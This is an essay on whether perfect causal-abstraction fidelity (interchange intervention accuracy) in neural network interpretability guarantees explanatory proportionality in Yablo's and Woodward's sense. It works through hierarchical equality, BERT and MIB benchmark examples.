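# Causal abstraction fidelity and explanatory proportionality

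## What proportionality asks and what causal abstraction measures

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a simple algorithm describes what a neural network computes. A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, called neurons. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them, so nobody can learn how the network works by reading its code. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the network's internals. Researchers propose a short algorithm that a person can follow, make matching changes inside the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two still produce the same outputs. The more often they do, the more faithfully the algorithm describes the network.

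In the philosophy of causation, proportionality requires a cited cause to include enough detail to account for its effect, and no more. Explaining a shipwreck by "the weather" probably gives too little detail, while listing the path of every raindrop gives too much.

Anyone with access to a neural network's connection strengths already has a complete causal account of it, because they can trace every multiplication from input to output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that such an account does not give people an understanding of the principles behind the network's behavior. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the trace. Proportionality is a standard for what to leave out, and causal abstraction is a test of the description that remains. It is an open question whether a description that passes the test also leaves out the right things.

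### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992. Its standard example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. The target is both red and scarlet, so an explanation could cite either property. But "she pecked because it was scarlet" leaves out that she would also have pecked at a crimson target. Woodward's essay *Proportionality* (2021) describes the opposite mistake, "she pecked because it had some color or other", which is too broad because Sophie doesn't peck at blue targets.

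Yablo was mainly interested in mental causation. If a brain state is sufficient to make someone wince, the pain seems to have no causal role. Yablo replies in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* that the pain may be the better candidate for the cause. The person would still have winced if the same pain had come about through a different arrangement of neurons, so the neural detail is surplus, just as the scarlet is for Sophie.

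Yablo makes proportionality exact by splitting it into two parts. The effect should *require* the cause, so that nothing less would have done, and the cause should be *enough* for the effect, so that nothing more was needed. One property *screens off* another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first property occurred without the second. An effect requires a property when no more general property screens that property off, and a property is enough for the effect when it screens off all the more specific ones.

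*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* applies the definition to Sophie. If the target had been red but not scarlet, say crimson, she would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet, and the pecking did not require scarlet. If the target had been brightly colored but not red, it might have been green, and she might not have pecked. Bright color therefore fails to screen off red, and by the set-up of the example so does every other property more general than red, so the pecking required red. Red is also enough, because for any particular shade of red, Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without having that shade. Only red satisfies both halves of the definition.

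### Woodward's version

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, rebuilt the idea around interventions. An intervention changes a variable in such a way that any change in the outcome comes about through that variable. On Woodward's account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Scarlet passes this minimal test, because Sophie stops pecking if we repaint the scarlet target blue. Woodward therefore accepts that the scarlet color caused the peck, and treats the explanation as true but faulty in some other way.

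Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, distinguishes two faults in causal claims. *Falsity* is asserting a dependence that does not exist, as in the claim that any color makes Sophie peck. *Omission* is failing to represent a dependence that does exist, as in the claim about scarlet, which does not convey what happens with crimson. On Woodward's formulation of proportionality, when rival claims about the same effect all pass the minimal test, the claim that more fully represents the pattern on which the effect depends is preferable, other things being equal.

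Woodward's version differs from Yablo's principle in three ways. First, Yablo treats proportionality as a condition on being a cause at all, while Woodward treats it as a virtue that true causal claims have to varying degrees. Second, Woodward applies it to the choice of variables, always relative to an effect that the explainer has already specified. Third, the 2018 formulation allows a coarse variable but does not require one. An earlier formulation also ruled out distinctions in the cause that make no difference to the effect, but Woodward dropped that clause in response to objections.

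### Two conditions

Yablo's definition compares properties that are either present or absent, but the variables in interpretability researchers' models can have any number of values. Two conditions extend proportionality to these variables. Stating them requires the term *realizer*, which means a particular low-level state that counts as an instance of a given high-level value, as scarlet and crimson both count as instances of red.

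The *screening-off condition* corresponds to "enough". It requires that, once the high-level value is fixed, the effect is the same whichever realizer is present. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward imposes this condition on any high-level cause and illustrates it with a gas. Many arrangements of molecules realize the same temperature. If those arrangements led to different pressures, the instruction "set the temperature to this value" would be ambiguous, and temperature would not count as a cause of pressure.

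The *non-redundancy condition*, which corresponds to "required", is that any two values of a cited variable differ in their effect in at least one context, where a context is a setting of the model's other variables. If Sophie pecked only when hungry, red and green would have the same effect whenever she had eaten, but the distinction would still meet the condition because it matters when she is hungry. Two values that have the same effect in every context fail the condition, because a coarser variable could merge them without losing anything.

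Three ways of describing the target's color show how the conditions come apart.

| Variable | Screening-off condition | Non-redundancy condition |
|---|---|---|
| Red / not red | Holds: every red makes Sophie peck and no other color does | Holds: the two values have different effects |
| One value for each hue | Holds trivially: each value has a single realizer | Fails: scarlet and crimson have the same effect |
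| Scarlet / not scarlet | Fails: "not scarlet" covers crimson and green, which have different effects | No clear verdict, because "not scarlet" has no single effect |

The last row is a little surprising. When the variable has only two values, the problem is that "not scarlet" is too coarse, even though "scarlet" sounded too specific. The variable with one value for each hue is the pure case of superfluous detail, because it predicts every peck correctly but separates many hues whose differences don't affect pecking.

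### Causal models and constructive abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical framework. Geiger and colleagues define a *causal model* as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. One of their examples has two variables. $X$ is a digit from 0 to 9, with 0 as its default, and $Y$ is True if $X$ is greater than 5 and False otherwise.

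An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. Setting $X$ to 8 makes $Y$ True. Setting $Y$ to True directly leaves $X$ at 0, and $Y$ no longer depends on $X$ during the intervention.

A neural network already fits this definition. Its neurons are the variables, its connection strengths and arithmetic determine the functions, and feeding it an input is an intervention on the input neurons. Networks also suit this kind of study unusually well because a researcher can read and overwrite any neuron exactly, whereas nobody can set one air molecule in a storm to a chosen velocity and rerun the storm.

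Comparing a network (the low-level causal model $L$) with a simple algorithm (the high-level causal model $H$) requires an *alignment map*, a rule for which network states count as which values of the high-level variables. To build one, the researcher first sorts the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. Then, for each variable's group, the researcher specifies which patterns of activity count as which value of that variable. Some patterns may have no label, but every high-level value must have at least one pattern that realizes it.

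The alignment map yields two translations. One, written $\tau$, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, wherever a corresponding one exists. The algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

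Here $L_i$ is the network under intervention $i$, and "Solve" is the state in which all of a model's functions agree, which is the state it reaches when run. On the left side of the equation, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right side, the researcher translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm. The relation holds only if the two results always match, for intermediate variables as well as for the output.

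### Three ways of discarding detail

Geiger and colleagues prove that an alignment map always breaks down into three simpler operations.

*Marginalization* removes a variable from a model and links its causes directly to its effects. For example, a small network can find the larger of two positive numbers using three middle neurons. One computes the first number minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The third adds the two numbers. The output is half the total of the three neurons. For the inputs 7 and 4, the middle neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, so the output is 7. Marginalizing the third neuron connects the two inputs directly to the output, which is then half of 3 + 0 + 7 + 4, or 7 again.

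*Variable merge* treats several variables as a single one. In the same network, the two remaining middle neurons can become one variable whose value is the pair (3, 0). This changes how the values are grouped but loses no information.

*Value merge* treats several values of one variable as a single value. For example, it can turn a variable with one value for each hue into the variable red / not red. Geiger and colleagues mention Yablo's pigeon when they define value merge.

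Three operations, applied in order, reproduce any alignment map: marginalizing the leftover neurons, merging each group of neurons into one variable, and merging the values that carry the same label. These operations can be applied to any model, but the result need not be an abstraction of it. In another of their examples, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y$ equals $X + 2$. If the two values of $X$ are merged, setting $X$ to 0 and setting it to 1 count as the same high-level intervention, but the first makes $Y$ equal 2 and the second makes it equal 3. No high-level function can return both, so the merged model fails the equation.

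### A worked case: hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues work through one example in full, the *hierarchical equality task*. The input is a row of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. The first two shapes form one pair and the last two another. The correct output is True if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and False if they match in exactly one. For example, triangle, square, triangle, square is True because neither pair matches, while triangle, triangle, triangle, square is False because only the first does. Of the 81 inputs, 45 are True and 36 are False.

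An obvious tree-shaped algorithm solves the task. The intermediate variable $Y_1$ records whether the two items in the first pair are the same, and $Y_2$ does this for the last pair. The output $Z$ is True if $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ have the same value.

The network in the example represents each shape by the activity of two neurons, so it has eight input neurons. These are followed by layers of intermediate neurons and two output neurons, one for True and one for False. The output counts as True if the True neuron is more active. Geiger and colleagues set the connection strengths by hand so that the network would carry out the tree-shaped algorithm. In their alignment, four neurons of the first intermediate layer correspond to $Y_1$, the other four correspond to $Y_2$, and the later intermediate neurons go into the leftover group.

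The researcher runs the network on an input, looks at the four neurons for $Y_1$, and labels their activity pattern with the value $Y_1$ has when the algorithm runs on the same input. A pattern that no input produces gets no label, so the test doesn't cover it. The natural way to impose a labeled pattern is to copy it from another run of the network.

In an *interchange intervention*, we run the network on one input, the base, while setting part of its internal state to what it would be on another input, the source. For example, Geiger and colleagues use (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base and (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source. Let $Y_1$ be the target.

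1. Run both models on the source. In the algorithm, $Y_1$ is "different", $Y_2$ is "same" and the output is False. In the network, record the activity of the four neurons for $Y_1$.
2. Run both models on the base. In the algorithm, $Y_1$ is "same", $Y_2$ is "different" and the output is again False.
3. Keep the base input in place and overwrite. In the algorithm, change $Y_1$ from "same" to "different". In the network, replace the activity of the four neurons with the activity recorded from the source.
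4. Let both models finish. The algorithm now has "different" for both pairs and returns True. The network agrees if its True neuron comes out ahead.

This pair of inputs is a good test because both produce False without the intervention. The output would stay False if the four neurons did nothing, or if they only carried the source's final answer to the output.

An intervention on one intermediate variable has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and an intervention on both has 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues supply code that confirms the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. Because they built the network to agree, this demonstrates exact abstraction but is not a discovery about networks. When a network learns the same task from examples, researchers can't tell from its connection strengths whether it uses the algorithm, so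 they have to search for an alignment.

The tree-shaped algorithm also meets both conditions. Six of the nine possible ordered pairs of shapes count as "different". The hand-set connections use the numerical difference between two shapes' codes, so a triangle with a square and a square with a pentagon can produce different activity in the four neurons. Swapping one of these activity patterns for the other doesn't change the output, so the screening-off condition holds. $Y_1$ meets the non-redundancy condition because switching it between "same" and "different" flips the output whatever $Y_2$ is. The individual shapes also meet it, but only because making a difference in one context is enough. Changing the first shape from a triangle to a square makes no difference when it is paired with a pentagon, but it does when it is paired with a triangle.

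### From exact abstraction to a score

Exact abstraction gives no credit to an algorithm that describes a network nearly all of the time. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) does. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Out}(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))) = \mathrm{Out}(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big]$$

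The inner bracket is 1 if the two outputs match after intervention $i$ and 0 otherwise. $P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. If all 6,561 interventions on $Y_1$ were equally likely and a trained network matched the tree-shaped algorithm on 5,905 of them, its IIA for that variable would be 0.90. Unlike the exact equation, IIA does not compare intermediate variables directly, because "Out" selects the output.

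An example from the Stanford AI Lab shows what the score adds to an ordinary accuracy test. A network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. With 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the hypothesis predicts that swapping in the source's partial sum, 9, will give 9 + 5 = 14. Suppose the swapped neuron actually holds the sum of the *last* two numbers. The swap then brings in 11, and the network returns 1 + 11 = 12. Both methods always produce the correct total, so a test of inputs and outputs alone could not distinguish them. The Stanford researchers report that real models, too, can have perfect behavioral accuracy and imperfect IIA.

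IIA has become a usual measure of *fidelity*, the degree to which a high-level model predicts the effects of interventions on the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, still describes it as a graded metric of faithfulness. It is one member of a large family, however. The general formula of Geiger and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}))\big],$$

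and it leaves three things for the researcher to choose. The similarity function $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how closely two high-level states agree. The distribution $P$ settles which interventions count and how much. The summary statistic $\mathbb{S}$ boils all the comparisons down to one number. IIA fixes the similarity function as a plain match of outputs and the statistic as an average, and leaves the distribution open.

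The same models and alignment can get very different scores depending on these choices. Geiger and colleagues consider a low-level model that adds whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. The alignment rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. The models agree on 12 + 25, since 37 rounds down to 30 and 10 + 20 is 30. They disagree on 17 + 25, since 42 rounds down to 40 but the high-level model still gives 30. The models differ by exactly ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which is the case for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and agree otherwise. With absolute difference as the similarity function and the average as the statistic, the error is 4.5, the figure Geiger and colleagues give. With the maximum instead of the average, it is 10. With exact match as the similarity function, the average agreement is 55 percent. If the distribution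 includes only numbers that end in 0 to 4, the models always agree.

If the distribution includes only interventions in which base and source are the same input, every swap replaces a value with itself, and IIA reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy.

Neither formula counts the values of a high-level variable or compares the model with a coarser one. The score depends on whether the model's predictions are correct, while proportionality also concerns how much detail the model uses to make them. Perfect fidelity therefore leaves open whether the causes a high-level model cites are proportional to their effects.

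There are four answers to whether perfect fidelity guarantees proportionality. The first is yes, because merging values passes the test only if the discarded details make no difference. The second is no, because a model can predict every intervention correctly while keeping distinctions that change nothing, so a faithful explanation can still be too detailed. The third identifies proportionality with the coarsest faithful description. This is in line with the account in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, where a proportional cause is one at the highest level that still has definite effects under intervention. The fourth is that purpose and generalization determine the right level of detail. This view can draw on *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which ties explanation to manipulation and control and to answering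 questions about how things might have gone differently.

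## The view that perfect fidelity secures proportionality

The argument that perfect fidelity secures proportionality relies on value merge. If a model still has a fidelity of 1 after a researcher merges values, the discarded details made no difference to the output, which is what proportionality seems to require.

Few authors state this argument outright. It is partly reconstructed from remarks about abstraction, relevance and explanation, and it goes further than any one of those remarks.

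### The remarks behind the view

*Causal Abstraction* makes the clearest link to proportionality. After defining value merge, Geiger and colleagues advise that a model's grain should "guarantee that cited causes can be proportional to their effects". They add that this is relative to an explanatory purpose, and they don't claim that passing the test proves the grain right. They make a stronger claim about marginalization, writing that their definition of it essentially guarantees perfect stability. Philosophers call a causal relation stable if it persists when background conditions change. A defender of the view expects value merge to secure proportionality in the same way.

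Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) make the strongest claim for the score itself in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They write that when IIA is 1, "the causal model is an explanation of how the network behaves", but they don't mention proportionality.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to providing the missing step. It describes the researcher's task as finding high-level regularities that abstract away from irrelevant low-level details. For the view to hold, a perfect score must show that the discarded details were irrelevant, and a short proof establishes this for one kind of detail.

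### From a perfect score to screening off

Suppose two source inputs both give a high-level variable $V$ the value $v$ but produce different activity patterns, $r$ and $r'$, in the neurons for $V$. These patterns are two realizers of $v$. Let $L(b; r)$ be the network's output on base input $b$ after a researcher copies $r$ into those neurons, and let $H(b; v)$ be the algorithm's output on $b$ with $V$ set to $v$.

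1. Copy $r$ into the network. Because IIA is 1, the network's output matches the algorithm's, so $L(b; r) = H(b; v)$.
2. Copy in $r'$ instead. The algorithm's variable again takes the value $v$, so its prediction is the same, and $L(b; r') = H(b; v)$.
3. Both network outputs equal the same prediction, so $L(b; r) = L(b; r')$.

Swapping one realizer for the other therefore cannot change the output in any context that the researcher tested. This is the screening-off condition. Woodward's closely related notion of *conditional irrelevance* applies when, once the high-level variables are fixed, further variation in the low-level ones makes no difference to the effect. Each interchange intervention only compares the network with the algorithm, but a full set of successes also shows that all the realizers of a value have the same effect on the network's output.

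If a variable lumps together two patterns that lead to different outputs on some base input, the algorithm makes the same prediction for both, so at least one of the two swaps must fail. For example, a program might mimic Sophie the pigeon, who pecks at all shades of red, and see scarlet, crimson, green and blue equally often. If the high-level variable is scarlet / not scarlet, the best available prediction for "not scarlet" is that she won't peck. That is wrong for crimson, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is at most 0.75, compared with 1 for red / not red.

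Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate a training method with a tiny network in which the condition first fails and then holds. The network receives two truth values, coded as 1 and 0, and should return True only if both are true. One hidden neuron computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second. The other computes 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds the two neurons' values, subtracts 1, and returns True if the result is above zero. It gives the correct output for all four possible inputs.

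In the algorithm, $V_1$ represents the first truth value and corresponds to the first neuron. "True" has two realizers in that neuron: 0.5, when both inputs are true, and 0.45, when only the first is. In a base where both inputs are true, the second neuron holds 0.55, and the algorithm predicts True whichever realizer is copied into the first neuron. Copying in 0.5 gives a total of 0.05, and the network returns True, but copying in 0.45 gives exactly 0, and the network returns False. Across both variables, Geiger and colleagues find six such errors in 32 interventions, which gives an IIA of 81.25 percent.

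Their method then adjusts the connection strengths to make the network agree with the algorithm under interchange interventions. After one adjustment, IIA is 100 percent. The two realizers still differ, at about 0.50 and 0.55, and on the same base they lead to totals of about 0.18 and 0.23. But both totals are above zero, so the difference no longer affects the output label, which is all that a perfect IIA guarantees.

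Geiger and colleagues had already drawn a similar conclusion in 2021 about a network that adds three numbers. If every swap of the first partial sum succeeds, the source inputs 4, 5, 6 and 2, 7, 1 must have the same effect, because the first two numbers add up to 9 in both. The swapped neurons may still carry traces of the source's third number, but those traces play no causal role there.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) makes the broader claim that a perfect IIA for all variables indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models, but the proof covers only the interventions researchers test.

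A score just below 1 supports a weaker guarantee. If we draw a base and a source at random, then draw a second source that gives the variable the same value, the two swaps can produce different outputs only if at least one swap fails. The probability that the outputs differ is therefore at most $2(1 - \mathrm{IIA})$, which is 14 percent for an IIA of 0.93.

### A trained network that passes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a network on the hierarchical equality task and asked whether it had learned the tree-shaped algorithm by itself. They replaced the three shapes with random lists of numbers, and the network answered perfectly even for objects absent from its training data.

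A trained network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. The activity of a layer is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, and a variable can lie along a direction between the axes. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such directions:

1. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions each high-level variable gets.
2. The program starts with a random rotation of the layer's axes.
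3. It runs the network on a base and a source, describes both activity patterns in the rotated axes, and copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base. It then rotates back and lets the network finish.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The last two steps repeat many times. Only the rotation changes, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

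In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both equality variables. With fewer dimensions per variable, it reached 0.88 and 0.97. An exhaustive search through groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60, and the closest whole-neuron match to the learned rotation scored 0.73. In the second and third layers, the network's scores were between 0.50 and 0.57, and guessing would give about 0.5. These are the best of three runs, scored on the data that the search used.

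Geiger and colleagues also tested a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. It solves the task just as well, but its IIA in the first layer stayed between 0.49 and 0.52.

The value "same" matters for proportionality because it has many realizers, since any object paired with itself is one. An IIA of 1.00 means that it doesn't matter which object it was, so the variable can leave out the object's identity. The researchers then searched inside the directions for the first pair's equality for a part that encoded the first object's identity. They got 0.50 or 0.51, so the identity does not seem to be there in usable form.

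In a second experiment, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" in place of "car". DAS found a perfect alignment for a two-valued variable that records whether the first word entails the second. This time, however, the researchers could split the representation, and part of it encoded the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the supposed entailment variable was really a "data structure" holding two words. Which words they are makes no difference when a researcher swaps the whole representation, but it does when the researcher swaps one word and keeps the other, so the perfect score established screening off only for swaps of the whole representation.

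### Larger tests on language models

Two years before DAS, Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried interchange interventions on BERT with a harder set of sentence pairs, full of quantifiers and negations ("every silly professor sells not every book"). BERT correctly labeled 88.5 percent of the test pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, compared with 46.3 percent for a BiLSTM, an older type of network. The researchers suspected that BERT did better because it had learned something like the algorithm that generated the labels, which works out how matching phrases relate and combines the results step by step.

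For each phrase variable, they took 1,000 examples that the network had labeled correctly and tested swaps on all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location. They then looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions, rather than averaging the results. They required the set to include at least one swap that should change the answer, because otherwise a location with no influence could pass. BERT had a sizable set for almost every variable, and the BiLSTM's sets were much smaller.

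The proof of screening off applies in full within such a set. But the researchers picked the set by looking at which swaps had succeeded, so it cannot be used to predict which new sentences the algorithm will describe.

Later work went back to averages. Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which has a track for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm inside language models. They keep only examples that the model answers correctly and choose pairs of inputs for which swapping different variables should produce different outputs. In the multiple-choice task, for example, the algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base has choices A, B, C and D with the answer in second place, and the source has P, Q, R and S with the answer in fourth. Swapping in the source's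 position should produce D, and swapping in its letter should produce S.

The table gives the IIA, in percent, that DAS reached in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues did not report Qwen-2.5 results for the last three tasks.

| Task | Variable | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, object colors | Position of answer | 93 | 91 | 100 |
| Multiple choice, object colors | Letter of answer | 97 | 100 | 95 |
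| Multiple choice, school science | Position of answer | 88 | 84 | – |
| Multiple choice, school science | Letter of answer | 94 | 99 | – |
| Facts about cities | Continent | 85 | 83 | – |
| Facts about cities | Country | 67 | 64 | – |
| Facts about cities | Language | 70 | 70 | – |
| Two-digit addition | Carried one | 35 | 65 | – |

The position variable in the color task comes close to what the view requires. Almost any question with its answer in fourth place can serve as the source, whatever object and letters it contains. This variable's averages over all layers are lower, at 77 or 78 percent, so the result depends on choosing the right layer.

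Scores for the carried one were low. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to more than nine, so the algorithm carries a one. Swapping in the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Gemma-2 did no better than chance. Llama-3.1 scored 65 percent, but under the bound above, realizers of the same value could still disagree as much as 70 percent of the time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. Because a low score is compatible with either explanation, it is weaker evidence against an algorithm than a perfect score is for one.

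Later that year, entrants in a competition on the same benchmark tried more flexible mappings. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team's non-linear versions of DAS raised Llama-3.1's best scores for the city facts to 89, 79 and 79 percent. The score for the carried one stayed at 65 percent. They warn that very flexible mappings may find variables that the network doesn't use.

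### Where the proof stops

A perfect score secures more of proportionality on some accounts than on others, and Woodward's 2018 formulation is the most favorable to the view. A perfect score rules out falsity on the tested interventions, because every difference in output that the algorithm predicts also occurs in the network. It also rules out omission within the neurons for each variable, because no difference between realizers of the same value affects the output. Woodward no longer requires a cause to be free of idle distinctions, so a defender of the view can argue that a perfect score is enough on his account. Yablo's definition and the non-redundancy condition have further requirements.

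The proof compares two realizers of the *same* value, so it doesn't rule out a needlessly fine variable with an IIA of 1. Suppose the algorithm gives the same output for two different values, $v$ and $w$, in every context. Merging them would lose nothing, but IIA will still be 1 if the network matches every prediction for both. If the algorithm wrongly predicted different outputs for $v$ and $w$, some swap would fail and the score would drop. When it predicts the same output for both, no swap can show that the distinction is unnecessary.

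## The view that a faithful explanation can still be too detailed

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 shows that an explanation is faithful, but if no swap can expose an unnecessary distinction, it does not show that the explanation is proportional. The case for this view is partly mathematical, and *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, supplies most of the premises. The rest of the case comes from trained networks, where researchers have repeatedly found several faithful descriptions of the same behavior.

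### Two trivial perfect abstractions

Every network is a perfect abstraction of itself. If each neuron is its own high-level variable and each level of activity is its own value, the alignment map changes nothing, so every swap has the same result in both models and IIA is 1. But nobody learns anything from this "explanation", because it is the complete trace that a useful explanation would shorten.

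Geiger and colleagues prove more generally that any reversible rewriting of a network's variables gives an exact match. The rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns are one example, since they discard nothing.

The model at the other extreme has only two variables, an input and the output it causes. Any behavior has a model like this. For the hierarchical equality network, it is a table with 81 entries, one for each input. The model has no intermediate variables to swap, so the only possible intervention is to choose an input, and IIA is the share of inputs for which the table matches the network's output. If a researcher copies the table from the network, that share is 1.

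Geiger and colleagues use the two-variable model to describe LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behavior on similar inputs. Two networks that behave identically get the same LIME explanation, even if they work differently inside. Geiger and colleagues conclude that such methods reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

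The table omits everything inside the network, but it is still too detailed in one respect. Its only cause has 81 values, and 45 of them have the same effect.

### The models in between

Exact matches also compose, so if one model exactly abstracts the network and a second model exactly abstracts the first, the second also exactly abstracts the network. A researcher can therefore simplify a network in small steps, and every model along the way has an IIA of 1 as long as each step is exact.

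Geiger and colleagues illustrate such a series with bubble sort, a simple procedure for putting a list in order. It moves along the list, swaps any two neighbors that are in the wrong order, and repeats until nothing changes. The list 4, 3, 1 becomes 3, 1, 4 after one pass and 1, 3, 4 after two. They describe the procedure with four models:

1. The most detailed model has a variable for every comparison, every number on its way along the list, and every position after every pass.
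2. Marginalizing the comparisons and the moving numbers leaves only the list after each pass.
3. Merging the passes gives one variable for each position, whose value is that position's whole history. For the first position, this is 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on.
4. Merging values keeps only the number on which each history settles, which is 1 for the first position.

Geiger and colleagues move from one of the four models to the next by supposing that someone no longer cares about a certain detail. They could not have used the degree of fit to guide these moves, because all four models fit perfectly.

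### Two, seven or nine values

The hand-built network for the equality task shows the same thing with a single variable. In the usual algorithm, the variable for the left pair of shapes has two values, "same" and "different". A more detailed version could split "different" into six values, one for each ordered pair of unequal shapes, such as "triangle, square" and "square, triangle", making seven in total. A still more detailed version could also split "same" into three values, one for each shape, making nine. In all three versions, the last step uses only whether the two shapes match.

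Suppose the network's two-number code for a triangle is (1, 0) and its code for a square is (0, 2). The four neurons for the left pair subtract each code from the other and replace negative results with zero. A triangle followed by a square then gives the pattern 1, 0, 0, 2, and a square followed by a triangle gives 0, 1, 2, 0. Two identical shapes always give 0, 0, 0, 0. Geiger and colleagues choose the codes at random, so the six unequal pairs produce six different patterns, for seven in total.

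If the base input's left shapes match and the source input begins with a square and a triangle, the swap sets the left-pair variable to "different" in the two-valued algorithm and to "square, triangle" in the other two. The last step treats these values alike, so all three algorithms predict the same output. Their predictions also match for every other one of the 6,561 combinations of base and source. Since the network's output always matches the two-valued algorithm's prediction, it always matches the other two predictions as well.

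| Values of the left-pair variable | IIA | Exact abstraction | Non-redundancy condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two: same, different | 1 | Yes | Holds |
| Seven: same, and each unequal pair | 1 | Yes | Fails: the six unequal pairs have the same effect |
| Nine: every ordered pair | 1 | No: one activity pattern would need three labels | Fails: the three equal pairs also have the same effect as one another |

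These are three of the 1,015 versions of the variable that never mix equal with unequal pairs, since there are 5 ways to group the three equal pairs and 203 ways to group the six unequal ones. All 1,015 have an IIA of 1. The 203 that keep the equal pairs together are also exact abstractions. Only the two-valued version meets the non-redundancy condition.

The seven-valued variable is the stronger counterexample, because it satisfies the formal definition as well as the score. It also meets the screening-off condition trivially, since each value has a single realizer. Everything it represents is accurate, because the network has a different state for each unequal pair. But the differences between those states don't affect the output, so the variable is disproportionate on Yablo's account, though not on Woodward's 2018 formulation.

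### Why the score misses the nine-valued variable's fault

The nine-valued variable has a different problem, which is that the activity pattern 0, 0, 0, 0 would need three labels, and an alignment map can give each pattern at most one. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when researchers label patterns by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. If two inputs produce the same pattern in the network but different values in the algorithm, the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

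IIA does not detect this because it compares only outputs. Suppose the source begins with two squares. The researcher sets the algorithm's variable to "square, square" and copies 0, 0, 0, 0 into the network. The variable now records which shape appeared, but the neurons do not, because two triangles would also have produced 0, 0, 0, 0. The outputs still match because the algorithm never uses the shape's identity.

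*Causal Abstraction* defines IIA only for a valid alignment map, so strictly speaking the nine-valued variable should have no IIA score. Researchers often don't check whether the map is valid. *MIB*, the 2025 interpretability benchmark, defines abstraction as agreement between outputs under matched interchange interventions, and the nine-valued algorithm meets that definition.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Erik compares several tests of this kind and warns that an IIA of 100 percent does not imply a valid causal abstraction. In an extreme case, the network and the algorithm both produce the same constant output, so the algorithm can contain any machinery and still pass. Erik calls such machinery "hallucinated circuits". There is a theorem that a perfect score does imply abstraction when the algorithm has only one intermediate variable, but it has to assume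 that each activity pattern has a single label, because the nine-valued variable would otherwise be a counterexample.

Comparing intermediate states as well as outputs would close this gap, but it would not make explanations proportional. Erik notes that full causal abstraction excludes hallucinated mechanisms but can still admit irrelevant ones. The nine-valued variable contains hallucinated detail because it separates states that are identical in the network. The detail in the seven-valued variable is real but irrelevant, so a stricter test of fidelity would not exclude it.

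### One boundary or two in Alpaca

Hand-built examples show that this problem is possible, and researchers also find it in trained networks. For example, Geiger and colleagues could split BERT's entailment variable into word identities.

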